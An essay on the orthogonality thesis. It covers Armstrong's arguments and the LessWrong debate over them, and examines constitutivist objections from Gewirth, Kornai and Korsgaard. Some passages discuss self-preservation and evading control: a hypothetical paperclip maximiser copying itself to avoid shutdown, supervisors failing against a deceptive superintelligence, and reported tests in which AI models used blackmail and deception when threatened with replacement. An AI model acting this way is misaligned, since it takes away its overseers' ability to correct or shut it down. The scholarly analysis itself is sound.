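The version of *General purpose intelligence* that Armstrong posted on LessWrong in 2012 has no paragraph about moral realism. It mentions Bostrom's claim about the Humean theory and then goes straight to the arguments for orthogonality.

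In the comments, Armstrong asked a critic whether the paper should have discussed moral realism explicitly. The critic, apparently Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who works on decision theory, had suggested that very intelligent agents might all arrive at the same goal. Armstrong said he had left out the term "moral realism" because "it raises defensive hackles if I start criticising a position directly".

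Armstrong told another reader that he was "deliberately avoiding that route" and hoped to get around the issue by writing about efficiency instead of rationality. A realist who read the paper could then still believe that all rational beings are moral, but worry that an AI might be efficient without being rational. When someone asked why he did not argue for that modest conclusion directly, he replied that he thought the stronger claim might work better.

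Avoiding a provocative term is a reasonable way to persuade people. But as one commenter pointed out, a moral realist would probably notice the conflict anyway, and would then find that the paper did not discuss her reasons.

Armstrong also had trouble stating those reasons. A reader challenged him to write the most damaging referee's report he could, as if he were one of the people he wanted to convince. He answered that he couldn't. He had read papers by realists and debated with philosophers, but their realism made no sense to him, and every work they recommended made it seem less likely. He said he could have argued for theism but not for moral realism, and he asked for help.

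Another reader asked him to describe the realists' position as charitably as he could. He described it as the view that any rational being who understood certain objective moral truths would be compelled to follow them. He then listed the arguments he had come across:

- Philosophers adjust the meaning of "rational" until it has moral implications, for example that a rational being must see its own pleasure as no more valid than anyone else's.
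- Human values converge.
- Societies have improved morally, so there must be a scale on which to measure the improvement.
- People make better moral decisions after thinking for a long time, so there must be a scale for this too.
- Philosophers define what it is for a claim to be capable of truth in ways that Armstrong considered word games.
- Some ways of making decisions are worse than others, so there must be a single best way.

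The example about pleasure is close to Nagel's argument about altruism, and Armstrong's complaint about it resembles Lenman's objection that rationalists build morality into the word "rational". But nothing on the list is an argument that moral judgement motivates people, even though the position Armstrong described depends on that claim.

The reader tried to help by inventing a realist called Sam. Sam believes in moral facts much as most people believe in physical objects, because we do better, with less effort, when we act as though they exist. Armstrong said he understood this position and found it interesting that it implied moral realism without what he called the usual consequence, that all agents converge on one ethics. Sam therefore had no grounds for rejecting the orthogonality thesis.

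With Sam's help, Armstrong had found that externalist moral realists can accept the orthogonality thesis. He could have cited externalists such as Brink as allies, and would then have had less reason to worry about provoking realists.

### The narrowed thesis

Armstrong conceded that Bostrom's thesis, "taken literally, is false". Like Bostrom, he made an exception for agents that want to be less intelligent, and he excluded all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excluded goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or take the agent twenty years to check. But he allowed impossible goals. An agent can try to disprove modus ponens within classical logic by trying to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

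Armstrong claimed only that certain agents are possible. He did not try to show that intelligence and goals can "freely vary", which he thought would be hard to define. Because we can always make an agent less intelligent, he only needed to defend the possibility of intelligent ones. His restricted thesis was that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", apart from the goals he had excluded.

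These exclusions do not beg the question against the motivating-belief objection, because the goal of making paperclips is simple and has nothing to do with intelligence. One commenter suggested, however, that an opponent could see the excluded goals, such as wanting to be stupid, as only the most obvious cases, and that most goals might be incompatible with high intelligence without our having noticed. Someone who makes the motivating-belief objection believes something like this. But we can explain exactly why an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay clever, and the objector would need to explain equally clearly why an agent that wants paperclips can't be clever.

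### An ideal agent for any goal

Armstrong's most abstract argument relies on AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the actions that lead to the most reward on average, given these weights.

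No computer could carry out AIXI's calculation, but according to Armstrong, no other agent that maximises a reward signal does better than AIXI by more than a fixed amount. The calculation is the same whatever the reward is for, so Armstrong concluded that we could pair AIXI with any goal whose achievement we can measure.

AIXI is a problem for the second premise of the motivating-belief objection, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know moral truths. It can predict what people will call wrong, but its calculation never requires it to judge that anything *is* wrong. An internalist can correctly reply that if AIXI has no moral beliefs, it is not a counterexample to the claim that moral beliefs always motivate. But an internalist who replies this way concedes that an agent can be superb at prediction and planning without any moral knowledge.

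Armstrong's draft overstated what AIXI can do by claiming that it could maximise any utility function, meaning any ranking of outcomes. A commenter replied that this was false, because AIXI can only maximise a signal it receives as input. If a camera counted paperclips and sent AIXI the total as a reward, a picture of paperclips would earn the same reward as real ones.

Armstrong thanked the commenter and rewrote the passage in terms of reward signals. This made it more accurate but weakened the argument, because one could now say that AIXI always has the same final goal, a high reward, whatever the signal is connected to. In the published version he added a different ideal agent, in which a computer outside the universe, with unlimited power and a decent understanding of physics, calculates what will happen and advises an obedient agent inside. This adviser predicts events in the world,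 so it can tell paperclips from pictures of them. Armstrong noted that measuring whether an agent has achieved its goal raises further problems, which he ignored.

Neither of these ideal agents could exist in our universe, so Armstrong imagined one of them designing the AI that, of those that could exist here, would best achieve the agent's goal. He argued that if the agent can succeed in the thought experiment, such an AI is possible.

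A realist who is also an internalist can reject this step without absurdity. Each goal may have a best possible real agent, but that agent need not be very intelligent. Perhaps minds with limited time and memory can become extremely intelligent only by developing concepts that also reveal moral truths. If so, the best possible paperclip maximiser would be fairly unintelligent, and even a designer with unlimited intelligence could not improve it. However, it is hard to see why having less memory than AIXI would make a mind more moral.

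### What a denier must believe

Armstrong tried to show how much someone has to believe in order to deny the thesis. There must be a goal, G, for which all of the following are true:

1. No efficient algorithm that could exist in the real world has goal G.
2. A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources could not create one.
3. A highly motivated human society could not create one in a million years, even with huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
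4. A human society with plenty of resources could not achieve G itself, however motivated it was.
5. No alien society could do these things either.
6. No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue G.
7. Evolution could not produce such an agent.

Armstrong called these extraordinarily strong claims. In the draft he added that until someone produced such a goal G, with strong arguments, we could take the orthogonality thesis as established in theory. He rightly left this sentence out of the published paper.

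The list makes the denier's position look more extravagant than it is, because, as Armstrong said, the later claims all follow from the first. Someone who says that nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass also has to believe that aliens can't do it, and that a whole society couldn't do it in a million years, but one proof covers every case. If intelligence brought moral knowledge, and that knowledge were irresistible, a single explanation would likewise cover most of Armstrong's list. Dai made this point about a similar list later in the draft, saying that his own hypothesis could explain many of the items and that the others did not seem very unlikely to begin with.

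Another commenter pointed out that the denier claims only that *some* goal satisfies these conditions, which is much easier to believe than that a randomly chosen goal does. Armstrong could reply that a few exceptions would not refute his thesis, because it is about "more or less any" goal. That is a good reply, but it means that a denier needs a great many such goals, and the list mentions only one.

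The claim about human societies is the most persuasive, because we can compare it with what people have done. Large, well-organised societies have certainly pursued terrible goals, and Armstrong thought that denying a society could achieve G contradicts everything we know about human nature. One commenter concluded instead that people would accept very few goals as their society's long-term goals. Armstrong suggested in a footnote that a threat could motivate them to design an AI with goal G. But people who work for G under threat of destruction have survival as their final goal, so they are not an example of agents that want G for its own sake.

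### From human goals to machine goals

Armstrong then turned to AIs that people might build. Some designs have a separate component that specifies the goal, and we could simply replace it. He accepted that many possible minds, including neural networks and humans, lack such a component, so he looked for arguments that would also apply to them.

Armstrong's best argument about human-level AI starts from the range of human goals. If even one person has ever had a certain goal, and we can build human-level AI, then it seems we could build an AI with a similar goal, for example by making a digital copy of that person's brain. His examples included saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who enjoyed watching executions. A commenter objected that some serial killers wish they didn't have their compulsion, and that many people with strong fetishes would be happy without them, so these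 may not be final goals. Armstrong replied that he only needed some people to fit the description.

He then suggested ways to go beyond the goals people already have. We could reward a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, we might take a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in distant countries and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". We could also combine two programs so that one punishes the other for failing to serve a given goal. Armstrong compared this to holding a gun to someone's head, which changes what she works for but not how intelligent she is.

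By Armstrong's test, the combined system has the goal it was made to serve, because it brings about the same result in a wide range of circumstances. This holds even if, as an internalist may say, the threatened program still wants only to survive. Someone who thinks that moral motives always override other motives would expect the program to let itself be erased rather than do something terrible, but the way people behave at gunpoint gives little support for this.

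These arguments shift the burden of proof. Everyone should admit that some intelligent people knowingly do cruel things, and an internalist has to explain this. She might say that their moral motives are too weak, or that they don't fully understand what they are doing. Either way, someone who expects intelligence to prevent cruelty has to explain why the same could not be true of a more intelligent machine. Armstrong's list of scientists with very different characters, including the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski, adds little, because he chose the examples himself and the difference in intelligence between Newton and the rest of us may be tiny compared with the difference between us and a superintelligence.

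### Designers who would resist convergence

Armstrong thought that the thesis was most vulnerable when applied to superhuman AI, because the process of creating such a machine, perhaps through many rounds of self-improvement, might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguished two ways in which the thesis could fail. According to "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we designed could have. According to "convergence", all superintelligences we designed would have one of a small set of goals, which Armstrong defined as a set smaller than the range of current human motivations.

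Armstrong argued that convergence is very unlikely because designers would try to prevent it. A designer has reason to make sure her machine keeps the goal she wants to achieve. If that goal is immoral, she will program the machine not to care about morality. Convergence would require nearly every such attempt to fail, even when the designer knows about the danger. It would also require self-improving machines to be unable to preserve their original goals.

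The argument about designers does not by itself refute an internalist, who thinks that moral knowledge *necessarily* motivates. If a highly intelligent machine with goal G is impossible, wanting to build one won't make it possible. Armstrong assumed that his earlier arguments had shown that such a machine could exist, so this argument shares the weaknesses of the one about AIXI. But it does make the second premise more important, because a designer who believed in motivating moral truths could try to stop her machine from learning them. The internalist would then have to explain why a sufficiently intelligent machine could not remain ignorant of them.

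Armstrong's argument also does not rule out a weaker form of convergence that a commenter described, in which a superintelligence can have any goal if its designers take great care, but any small error sends it towards the morally right one. People could then build a harmful superintelligence only on purpose. Armstrong's determined designers are doing that, so their success would not count against this view. He did reasonably ask why, if machines tend to miss the goals their designers intend, we should expect them to end up with a narrower range of goals rather than a much wider one.

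Armstrong also thought that convergence seems plausible mainly because of how people word it. He contrasted "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality", which sounds reasonable, with "All human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task", which sounds ridiculous. The comparison is useful but doesn't settle the matter, because a follower of Smith or Korsgaard would say that rationality and efficiency are different things and that her claim was only about rationality.

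Dai's objection to the draft was harder to deal with. He suggested that a machine might not be able to improve itself beyond a certain level without "philosophical ability", the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody can easily formalise. The same ability might reliably lead it to decide that some particular goal is right, in which case every agent above that level would have the same goal.

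Armstrong replied that this was an extraordinary claim about two undefined things, and asked whether it would sound as plausible with "mathematical ability" in place of "philosophical ability". Dai answered that how to make decisions and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do. Humans try to answer both by philosophical reasoning, while existing machines and animals answer neither that way, so perhaps a single ability is responsible. He added that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, so an ideal philosopher might decide that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary.

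Armstrong had two good answers to Dai's suggestion. First, some systems of axioms are worse than others because they contradict themselves, but it does not follow that there is a best system. Second, philosophical progress seemed to him to have been about making better decisions given a goal, not about having better goals. He still conceded that Dai's suggestion was at least an argument and provided a little evidence against his view.

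Armstrong was right not to dismiss Dai's suggestion. People have vague and conflicting desires, and sometimes use philosophy to decide what to want. Another participant in the discussion thought, in line with Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity, that an agent with a definite goal would not give it up just because it was arbitrary. This is probably true, but the first very intelligent machines might be as confused about their goals as we are. In that case, Armstrong's argument that agents protect their goals would not apply to them until they had settled on some. Dai's suggestion explains how their goals could converge without anyone intending it, though it does not show that philosophy would lead them all to the same goal.

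In a footnote to the published paper, Armstrong suggested that even if goals converge above some level of intelligence, we could connect many AIs that are each below that level and give the group any goal we liked. This might work if the members could achieve together what none could achieve alone. But if Dai was right that further progress requires philosophical ability, the group would need that ability too, and might then question its goal.

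### A question-answering system joined to an agent

Armstrong's strongest argument concerns what he called an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen under a certain policy. We could connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with any goal, G. The human-level AI would think of things it could do, ask the Oracle what each would lead to, and choose whichever best achieved G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. If no such agent is possible, Armstrong argued, then Oracles are impossible too.

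Armstrong described how to assemble a brilliant paperclip maximiser from two parts that each seem possible. One is an agent with a terrible goal, and we have already seen that human beings can have such goals. The other is an Oracle, which doesn't obviously need any goal of its own beyond answering questions. This goes further than asking readers to imagine the maximiser, which is the kind of defence that *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* warns against.

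The Oracle presents an internalist realist with a dilemma. If it can predict the world with superhuman accuracy but knows no moral truths, great intelligence does not bring moral knowledge, and the second premise of the motivating-belief objection is false. If it knows moral truths but only answers questions, moral knowledge does not always motivate, and the third premise is false. She could reply that the Oracle's moral knowledge would motivate it to refuse to help or to give misleading answers. This is consistent, but she then has to say that nobody could build a system that is extremely good at prediction and has no wish to interfere, which is much less attractive than her original claim that a wise *agent* would be good.

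She could also claim that the human-level AI would become moral by listening to the answers. But the AI need only ask how many paperclips each plan would produce, and it is hard to see how answers to that question would make it moral.

A more practical limitation is that a human-level AI can only ask about plans it has thought of, and a superintelligence might think of much better ones, so the combined system would choose extremely well but from a mediocre list. Armstrong could avoid this by letting the AI ask which plan would produce the most paperclips, but the Oracle would then have to search for plans as well as predict their results. The argument therefore works best if prediction and planning are closely related skills, as Armstrong thought they are. Any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its possible actions, and he thought it would be odd if we could make this skill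 available only to AIs with certain goals.

Armstrong wrote that, on the opposing view, an agent would automatically lose its ability to predict if its goals changed. This is unfair to internalists. They think that the knowledge behind a machine's predictions would stop it from being cruel, not that a kind machine would become stupid if someone made it cruel. But the Oracle argument also works against this version of the view.

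Armstrong's remaining arguments concern a superintelligence that does not share a given goal but serves it anyway, because less intelligent systems supervise it or because people control something it wants. He admitted that supervision would fail if the AI were so far beyond its supervisors that it could always deceive them. Armstrong concluded that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that nobody can control a superintelligent AI in any way. This does little to discredit the denial, because many people who accept the orthogonality thesis worry about superintelligence for the very reason that nobody may be able to control it.

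### Possible or likely?

Armstrong wrote that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. Critics often say he moves without justification from the claim that agents with almost any goal can exist to the claim that intelligence barely affects which goals an agent will have. Readers may then conclude that a superintelligent AI would probably not share our values.

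The word "constraint" can mean a limit on which goals are possible or on which are likely. The owner of a four-digit padlock can set it to any of 10,000 codes, so the lock does not constrain her choice. But people often choose birthdays or 1234, so some codes are more common than others. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to have any of a million goals even if nearly every superintelligence anyone built had one of the same ten.

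Armstrong's claim about constraint was probably only about which goals are possible. He introduced it as "still weaker" than his claim about which agents can exist, and said that his arguments could not prove the existence claim for agents that we could build. If he had meant that a machine's intelligence is almost no evidence of its *probable* goals, the new claim would not have been weaker, and nothing in the paper would have supported it.

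Armstrong's draft contained a section on what he called the Bayesian orthogonality thesis, which said that, as far as we know now, we could build superintelligent AIs with more or less any goals. A commenter objected that a Bayesian should be thinking about probabilities, not possibilities, and that treating all goals as equally probable would be clearly wrong. The commenter also expected a typical AI researcher to agree that a machine could have any goal and then add that his own approach would probably lead to a benevolent one. Armstrong answered that the paper was a first step, directed more at philosophers, and said he would try to add a disclaimer.

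Armstrong removed the Bayesian section in the published version. He also explained that the first AIs will come from a specific team with specific methods and aims, and that this team will probably focus on a narrow range of goals. He wrote that, for AI designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

This answers most of the criticism, but Armstrong's conclusion there is still ambiguous. He wrote that we "cannot rely on the agent being moral just because it is superintelligent". If "rely on" means "be certain of", his arguments support that conclusion. But in the ordinary sense, people rely on things that can fail, such as their brakes. To show that we should not rely on a superintelligence to be moral in this sense, he would have needed to say how likely it is to be immoral, which he did not try to do.

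### The moral philosophy he did cite

Four of the 15 works in the published bibliography are about moral philosophy, and none of them is from the debate about whether moral judgement motivates. Armstrong's draft cited only one of the four, Hume's *Treatise*. He used it to compare the orthogonality thesis with Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. He thought his thesis was narrower because "intelligence" and "final goals" have less moral content than "reason" and "morality". The comparison shows readers where the idea comes from, but Armstrong did not use any of Hume's arguments.

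Armstrong compared the instrumental goals that almost any AI might have, such as power, to the primary goods in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which are things that people want whatever else they want. His argument does not use the comparison, because he had already decided to discuss only final goals.

The other two works are Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* and a paper by E. M. Adams that summarises it. Armstrong mentioned them because András Kornai had recently used Gewirth's theory as a starting point for research on the morality of AI. He used them to show that some people expect every intelligent agent to be moral, and that the thesis was therefore worth defending. Gewirth was the only moral philosopher in the bibliography whom Armstrong treated as an opponent, but Armstrong did not say where Gewirth's argument goes wrong.

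## Did the defenders answer the argument that agency itself commits an agent to morality?

The defenders did not answer the argument directly. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not discuss it, and Armstrong named it without examining its steps. Armstrong's descriptions of agents that someone could build do count against using the argument to predict that intelligent machines will behave well. They do not show where the argument goes wrong, although its critics had already found a serious fault in it.

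The argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because accepting them is part of being an agent. Similarly, anyone who plays chess is committed to moving bishops diagonally, whatever else she wants. Some constitutivists think that the norms of agency include moral norms.

A constitutivist objection starts from the goal a machine already has, whereas the motivating-belief objection starts from moral truths the machine would have to discover and then care about. If pursuing any goal commits an agent to respecting others, a paperclip maximiser is committed to respecting them too, even if there are no moral facts independent of agents. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung rejects an objection to the orthogonality thesis that combines moral realism with motivational internalism. A constitutivist could give up both views and still object to the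 thesis.

### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth, who taught philosophy at the University of Chicago, published the best-known argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* reconstructs it from the agent's own point of view, roughly as follows:

1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I cannot achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
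3. I therefore have a right to freedom and well-being.
4. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent therefore has the same right.

"Good" here means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards stealing as good. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, and anything that maintains or improves one's ability to act, such as education. Gewirth concluded that every agent must accept the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own.

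Gewirth argued that an agent who denies having moral rights contradicts something she already accepts. He did not try to derive these rights from the bare fact that agents exist. At first the agent claims them only to protect her own interests, which makes the claim "prudential". It becomes a moral claim when she must extend it to everyone to be consistent.

A paperclip maximiser could accept the first two steps, because it treats paperclips as worth making and can't make them if someone takes over its controls or destroys its hardware. The mathematical linguist András Kornai observed in *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014) that Gewirth's freedom and well-being resemble the instrumental goals Bostrom expected almost any agent to have. Bostrom's own paper therefore supports the first half of an argument against his thesis. But the maximiser would value its survival only as a means, and would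 let itself be destroyed if that led to more paperclips.

### From "I need this" to "I have a right to it"

Critics most often reject the step from needing freedom and well-being to having a right to them. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defended this step by supposing that an agent denies it. If the maximiser has no right to freedom and well-being, it is false that others ought to leave them alone. Others may then interfere, so it is permissible for the maximiser to lack freedom and well-being. But the maximiser has already accepted that it *must* have them, so denying the right leads it to contradict itself.

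A maximiser can need its factories and also recognise that nothing forbids people from destroying them, without contradicting itself. A chess player who needs her queen to win can likewise think both "I must keep my queen" and "my opponent may take it", because "must" refers to what she needs and "may" to what the rules allow.

Gewirth replied that "must" and "may" both rest on what the agent needs in order to act. The contradiction is then real, because the machine cannot both need something in order to act and be able to act without it. But on this reading, "others ought not to interfere" means only that the machine needs others not to interfere, so the engineers could agree and still switch it off.

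The same problem arises when the machine extends the claim to everyone. It has to accept that each person's needs require others to leave that person alone. It already knew this, since it can predict that people will resist being turned into paperclips, and knowing it gives the machine no reason to spare them. Gewirth's argument works only if "ought" expresses just the agent's own needs when the agent claims a right, but a real demand on the agent when others claim one.

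Martin Golding raised a different difficulty, which Gewirth called "very acute". An amoralist may decline to talk about rights or permissions at all, so refusing to say "I have a right" does not commit him to saying "others may interfere". In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams similarly questioned why an agent who wants to be left alone must see himself as making rules for others.

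Gewirth had answered this objection in his book. He argued that even an amoralist whose life is in danger must think "I ought to do what will save me". It follows, he argued, that the amoralist ought to be free to do it, and so other people ought not to stop him. He thought only someone who was not even minimally rational or "conatively normal" (roughly, having normal motivation) could refuse to make that first judgement.

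The maximiser can make that judgement without going any further. Suppose it is about to be shut down and calculates that copying itself to another computer would produce the most paperclips. In that sense, it "ought" to copy itself. It may also calculate that there will be fewer paperclips if the engineers stop it, but it does not follow that the engineers owe it anything, or that it must think they do. If a machine this strange is not "conatively normal", Gewirth's reply does not apply to it.

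Some critics also reject the final step, from one agent's rights to everyone's. A critique also called *Reason and Morality* argues that an agent could base its claim on something narrower than being an agent. A paperclip maximiser might say that it has rights because it makes paperclips, in which case people would have none. Gewirth has a fairly good reply. In a summary Toddington quotes, he held that being a prospective agent is a sufficient reason for claiming rights. The machine needs freedom because it has a purpose, and it would need it just as much if its purpose were to make staples. But this helps only if the machine has already claimed a right.

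Beyleveld (1991) classified all the criticisms made of Gewirth's argument by then and defended it against them, attributing the resistance to misunderstanding. Anyone writing about orthogonality from 2008 on could therefore have found the main objections and replies in one book.

### Kornai's hope for a theorem

Kornai proposed using Gewirth's argument to make AI safe, first in an Oxford conference talk posted online as *Bounding the Impact of AGI* (Kornai 2013) and then in the journal article. He thought physical barriers could never be reliable enough. He estimated that safety would require no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, whereas physicists know even their best-measured quantities to only about one part in 10¹². He concluded that only mathematics could guarantee such reliability.

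Kornai's model was the proof that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, not even a superintelligence, whatever its goals and however it rewrites itself. He wanted researchers to turn Gewirth's argument into a formal proof that would bind machines "to ethical principles the same way". He wrote that if the argument turned out to be free of error, it would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for machines able to understand it.

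Gewirth's argument would not by itself rule out an agent that violates people's rights. He concludes that such an agent contradicts itself, but agents can contradict themselves. By contrast, a machine will fail to square the circle whether or not it accepts the proof, because no such construction exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, strictly speaking, Gewirth has proven that rational agents must *hold* that all agents have rights. How they then act is a further question.

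Kornai saw this difficulty. He admitted that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live with it all the time. He noted that engineers can already design systems that keep working when their data are inconsistent. He therefore hoped for a second theorem, showing that any system of reasoning that outperformed one containing Gewirth's proof would also have to prove Gewirth's principle. Machines that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain those that didn't.

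Even this would not refute the orthogonality thesis. It would show that the best reasoners can prove the principle, but he would still have to show that they act on it. A machine might prove that it ought to respect people and still go on making paperclips.

Kornai also worried that machines might not recognise people as agents, much as people do not recognise termites as agents. This seems a smaller problem for a superintelligence, which would have to understand our plans to predict what we will do.

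The computer scientists Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have since carried out the formalisation that Kornai called for. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), they reconstructed Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Gewirth's premises are claims that each agent must make about itself, so they used a logic designed for words like "I" and "here". In that logic, "I am here" counts as valid because it is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else.

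Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found and fixed some minor problems in the argument, and said that they did not aim to defend Gewirth's theory against other theories. A program like Isabelle can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain axioms and definitions, but it can't confirm that these are true. Someone who denies that needing a thing gives one a right to it will reject whichever assumption links the two, but the formal version makes that assumption easier to find. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the steps of the computer proof correspond directly to steps in Gewirth's argument.

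Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, continued the project. They argued that a machine's alignment with human values may fade as it develops, while its rationality can only increase, so it is safer to base its ethics on its rationality. But they left open how the machine's theorem-proving part should relate to the part that pursues goals. They thought a principle such as Gewirth's might have to override the machine's other drives, and planned to try different designs in a restricted environment where a machine can only prove theorems.

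Yudkowsky had used his invented word "fuzzle" to describe this gap between reaching a conclusion and acting on it. If the designers have to close the gap themselves, agency does not guarantee good behaviour.

### What Armstrong's constructions show

Armstrong mentioned Gewirth only as a reason to defend the thesis. In *General purpose intelligence*, he described Gewirth as arguing that all agents must follow a principle that "causes them to behave" in accordance with others' rights. This description conflates Gewirth's claim about what agents must accept with Kornai's hope about what machines will do.

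Armstrong's construction arguments are a good reply to Kornai's hope. Suppose we join a question-answering Oracle to a human-level agent with a terrible goal. People already pursue terrible goals, whether or not they contradict themselves by doing so, and the Oracle's better predictions would only make such an agent more effective. Kornai would have to explain why the agent's inconsistency should eventually ruin its planning when intelligent criminals can still plan well.

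The constructions do not refute Gewirth, who could say that the combined system is inconsistent however well it works. He could also say that AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser, is not an agent in his sense if it never regards anything as good, so his principle does not apply to it. Both answers are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong could have made this point in a paragraph, and it would have answered Gewirth more directly than anything in his paper.

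### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Christine Korsgaard's 1986 paper had defended the possibility that reason itself guides action. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she tried to show that it does. She began with our ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. She argued that we answer by appealing to some idea of who we are, such as a parent or a citizen, but that these roles give us reasons only because we are beings who need reasons and can endorse them. She concluded that to value anything, we must value our own humanity. She then argued that reasons are never purely private, so we must value other people's humanity too.

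Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, describes Korsgaard's key idea as the "value-conferring ability of the valuer". Her view is a form of constructivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers in *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011). Constructivists hold that truths about what we ought to do are not fixed by facts independent of what rational agents would agree to.

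In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argued that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent rather than a collection of competing impulses, and that we can succeed at this only by following moral principles. She thought a bad action is still an action, but a defective one, just as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house.

The paperclip maximiser does not fit this account well. It may treat paperclips as valuable whether or not anyone has chosen them, and never conclude that its choice gives them value. It also has no trouble staying unified, since it has only one final goal. Korsgaard could reply that the machine does not reflect on its goal, so it acts only as animals do. But then her argument does not apply to it, and such an agent might still plan brilliantly.

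Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, attacked constitutivism in general. He imagined someone who is told that she doesn't count as an agent unless she aims to constitute herself as Korsgaard describes. She replies that others may classify her however they like, and that she is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. Enoch argued that the norms of agency have no authority over her unless she has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, the rules of chess don't give anyone a reason to play it.

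Constitutivists have replied to Enoch's objection in several ways. According to *The Shmagency Question* (2015), some of them argue that the norms of agency have authority because agency is inescapable, since nobody can ask for a reason to be an agent without already acting as one. The paper itself bases that authority on something else, but agrees that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

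Either reply might save constitutivism without refuting the orthogonality thesis. A machine can make paperclips without asking why it should be an agent. If the norms of agency apply only to agents, a shmagent that plans as well as an agent can ignore them without making a mistake.

An opponent of the thesis therefore has to show that no shmagent could plan that well. But if "agent" covers anything that chooses effective means to a goal, the norms that follow from agency seem to be mostly about choosing effective means. If being an agent requires reflecting on one's humanity or claiming rights, a superintelligent planner might not be an agent. Lenman had posed much the same dilemma about the word "rational" in 1999. A constitutivist could still argue that very high intelligence requires the more demanding kind of agency. Gewirth and Korsgaard were not writing about superintelligence, though,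 and their arguments do not establish that it does.

### What the early writers could have learned

Enoch published his paper in April 2006, two years before Yudkowsky's posts. Both described a being that escapes an argument meant to apply to everyone. Yudkowsky used his little grey man to show that we can always build a mind that a given argument will not persuade, while Enoch used his shmagent to ask whether the argument has any authority over such a mind.

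A constitutivist can accept Yudkowsky's grey man example and still say that the altered mind is no longer an agent, or is a defective one. Enoch replies that this label gives the mind no reason to change. Yudkowsky needed something like this reply, and he later made a similar point about withholding the word "intelligent" from a paperclip maximiser.

Yudkowsky would also have learned from the debate that the claim that a mind can always be built differently has a limit. A designer cannot remove a machine's tendency to take the means to its ends and still have a good planner, so some norms do seem to come with effective agency. Yudkowsky needed to explain why respect for other agents is not one of them, and the criticism of Gewirth's step from needs to rights would have given him an explanation.

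Bostrom's closest example to a shmagent is an alien system that has no beliefs or desires. But a shmagent, as usually defined, is as similar to an agent as possible. It can predict, plan and want paperclips, and lacks only whatever is supposed to commit agents to morality. A shmagent would have been a much better example for Bostrom because it fits his definition of intelligence. It also does not require anyone to doubt moral truth, and Enoch himself is a moral realist.

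Bostrom and Yudkowsky missed the constitutivist objection. Armstrong did not examine its steps, although his constructions do answer the prediction that Kornai based on it. His omission is the hardest to excuse, because he had named the argument and its main source. The argument was not obscure by then either. Enoch (2011) reported in *Shmagency revisited* that constitutivism seemed to be gaining ground, mostly through the work of Korsgaard and David Velleman.

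### Applications to AI agents in 2026

Recent writers have used these ideas to ask how people should treat AI agents. *Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies*, presented at a conference in Copenhagen in April 2026, starts from tests of 16 AI models in simulated companies, where models resorted to blackmail and deception when someone threatened to replace them or thwart their goals. The paper calls this "ostensible agency" and applies Gewirth's principle to the people who govern such systems. It argues that if they don't know whether a system is an agent, they should generally treat it as one, unless doing so creates a greater risk of harm to other agents. If keeping a system running conflicts with human safety, the paper supports shutting it down or containing it when nothing milder would be enough.

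This is almost the opposite of Kornai's proposal, because it does not rely on the machines to respect anyone's rights. The tests also raise a problem for his prediction: either the models are agents, and some agents respond to threats with blackmail, or they are not, and a system can pursue a goal strategically without being an agent in Gewirth's sense.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is closer to constitutivism. It asks which values people and digital agents could share just because both are agents, and suggests there may be many. It also imagines a digital "Psychopathy Pill" that would delete the part of an AI that works as its moral sense, and argues that a digital agent could freely decide not to take it. That may be true of an agent that already has a moral sense and values it. But if a pill could delete an AI's moral sense, a designer who wanted paperclips could leave that sense out from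 the start.

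## Would a system that is good at everything also be good at ethics?

A system that outperformed people at everything would be very good at working out what they consider right, and if there are moral truths, it might discover those too. But it wouldn't necessarily act on what it learned. Several critics of the orthogonality thesis have treated moral ability as one more kind of intelligence and assumed that a system with that ability would also have good goals.

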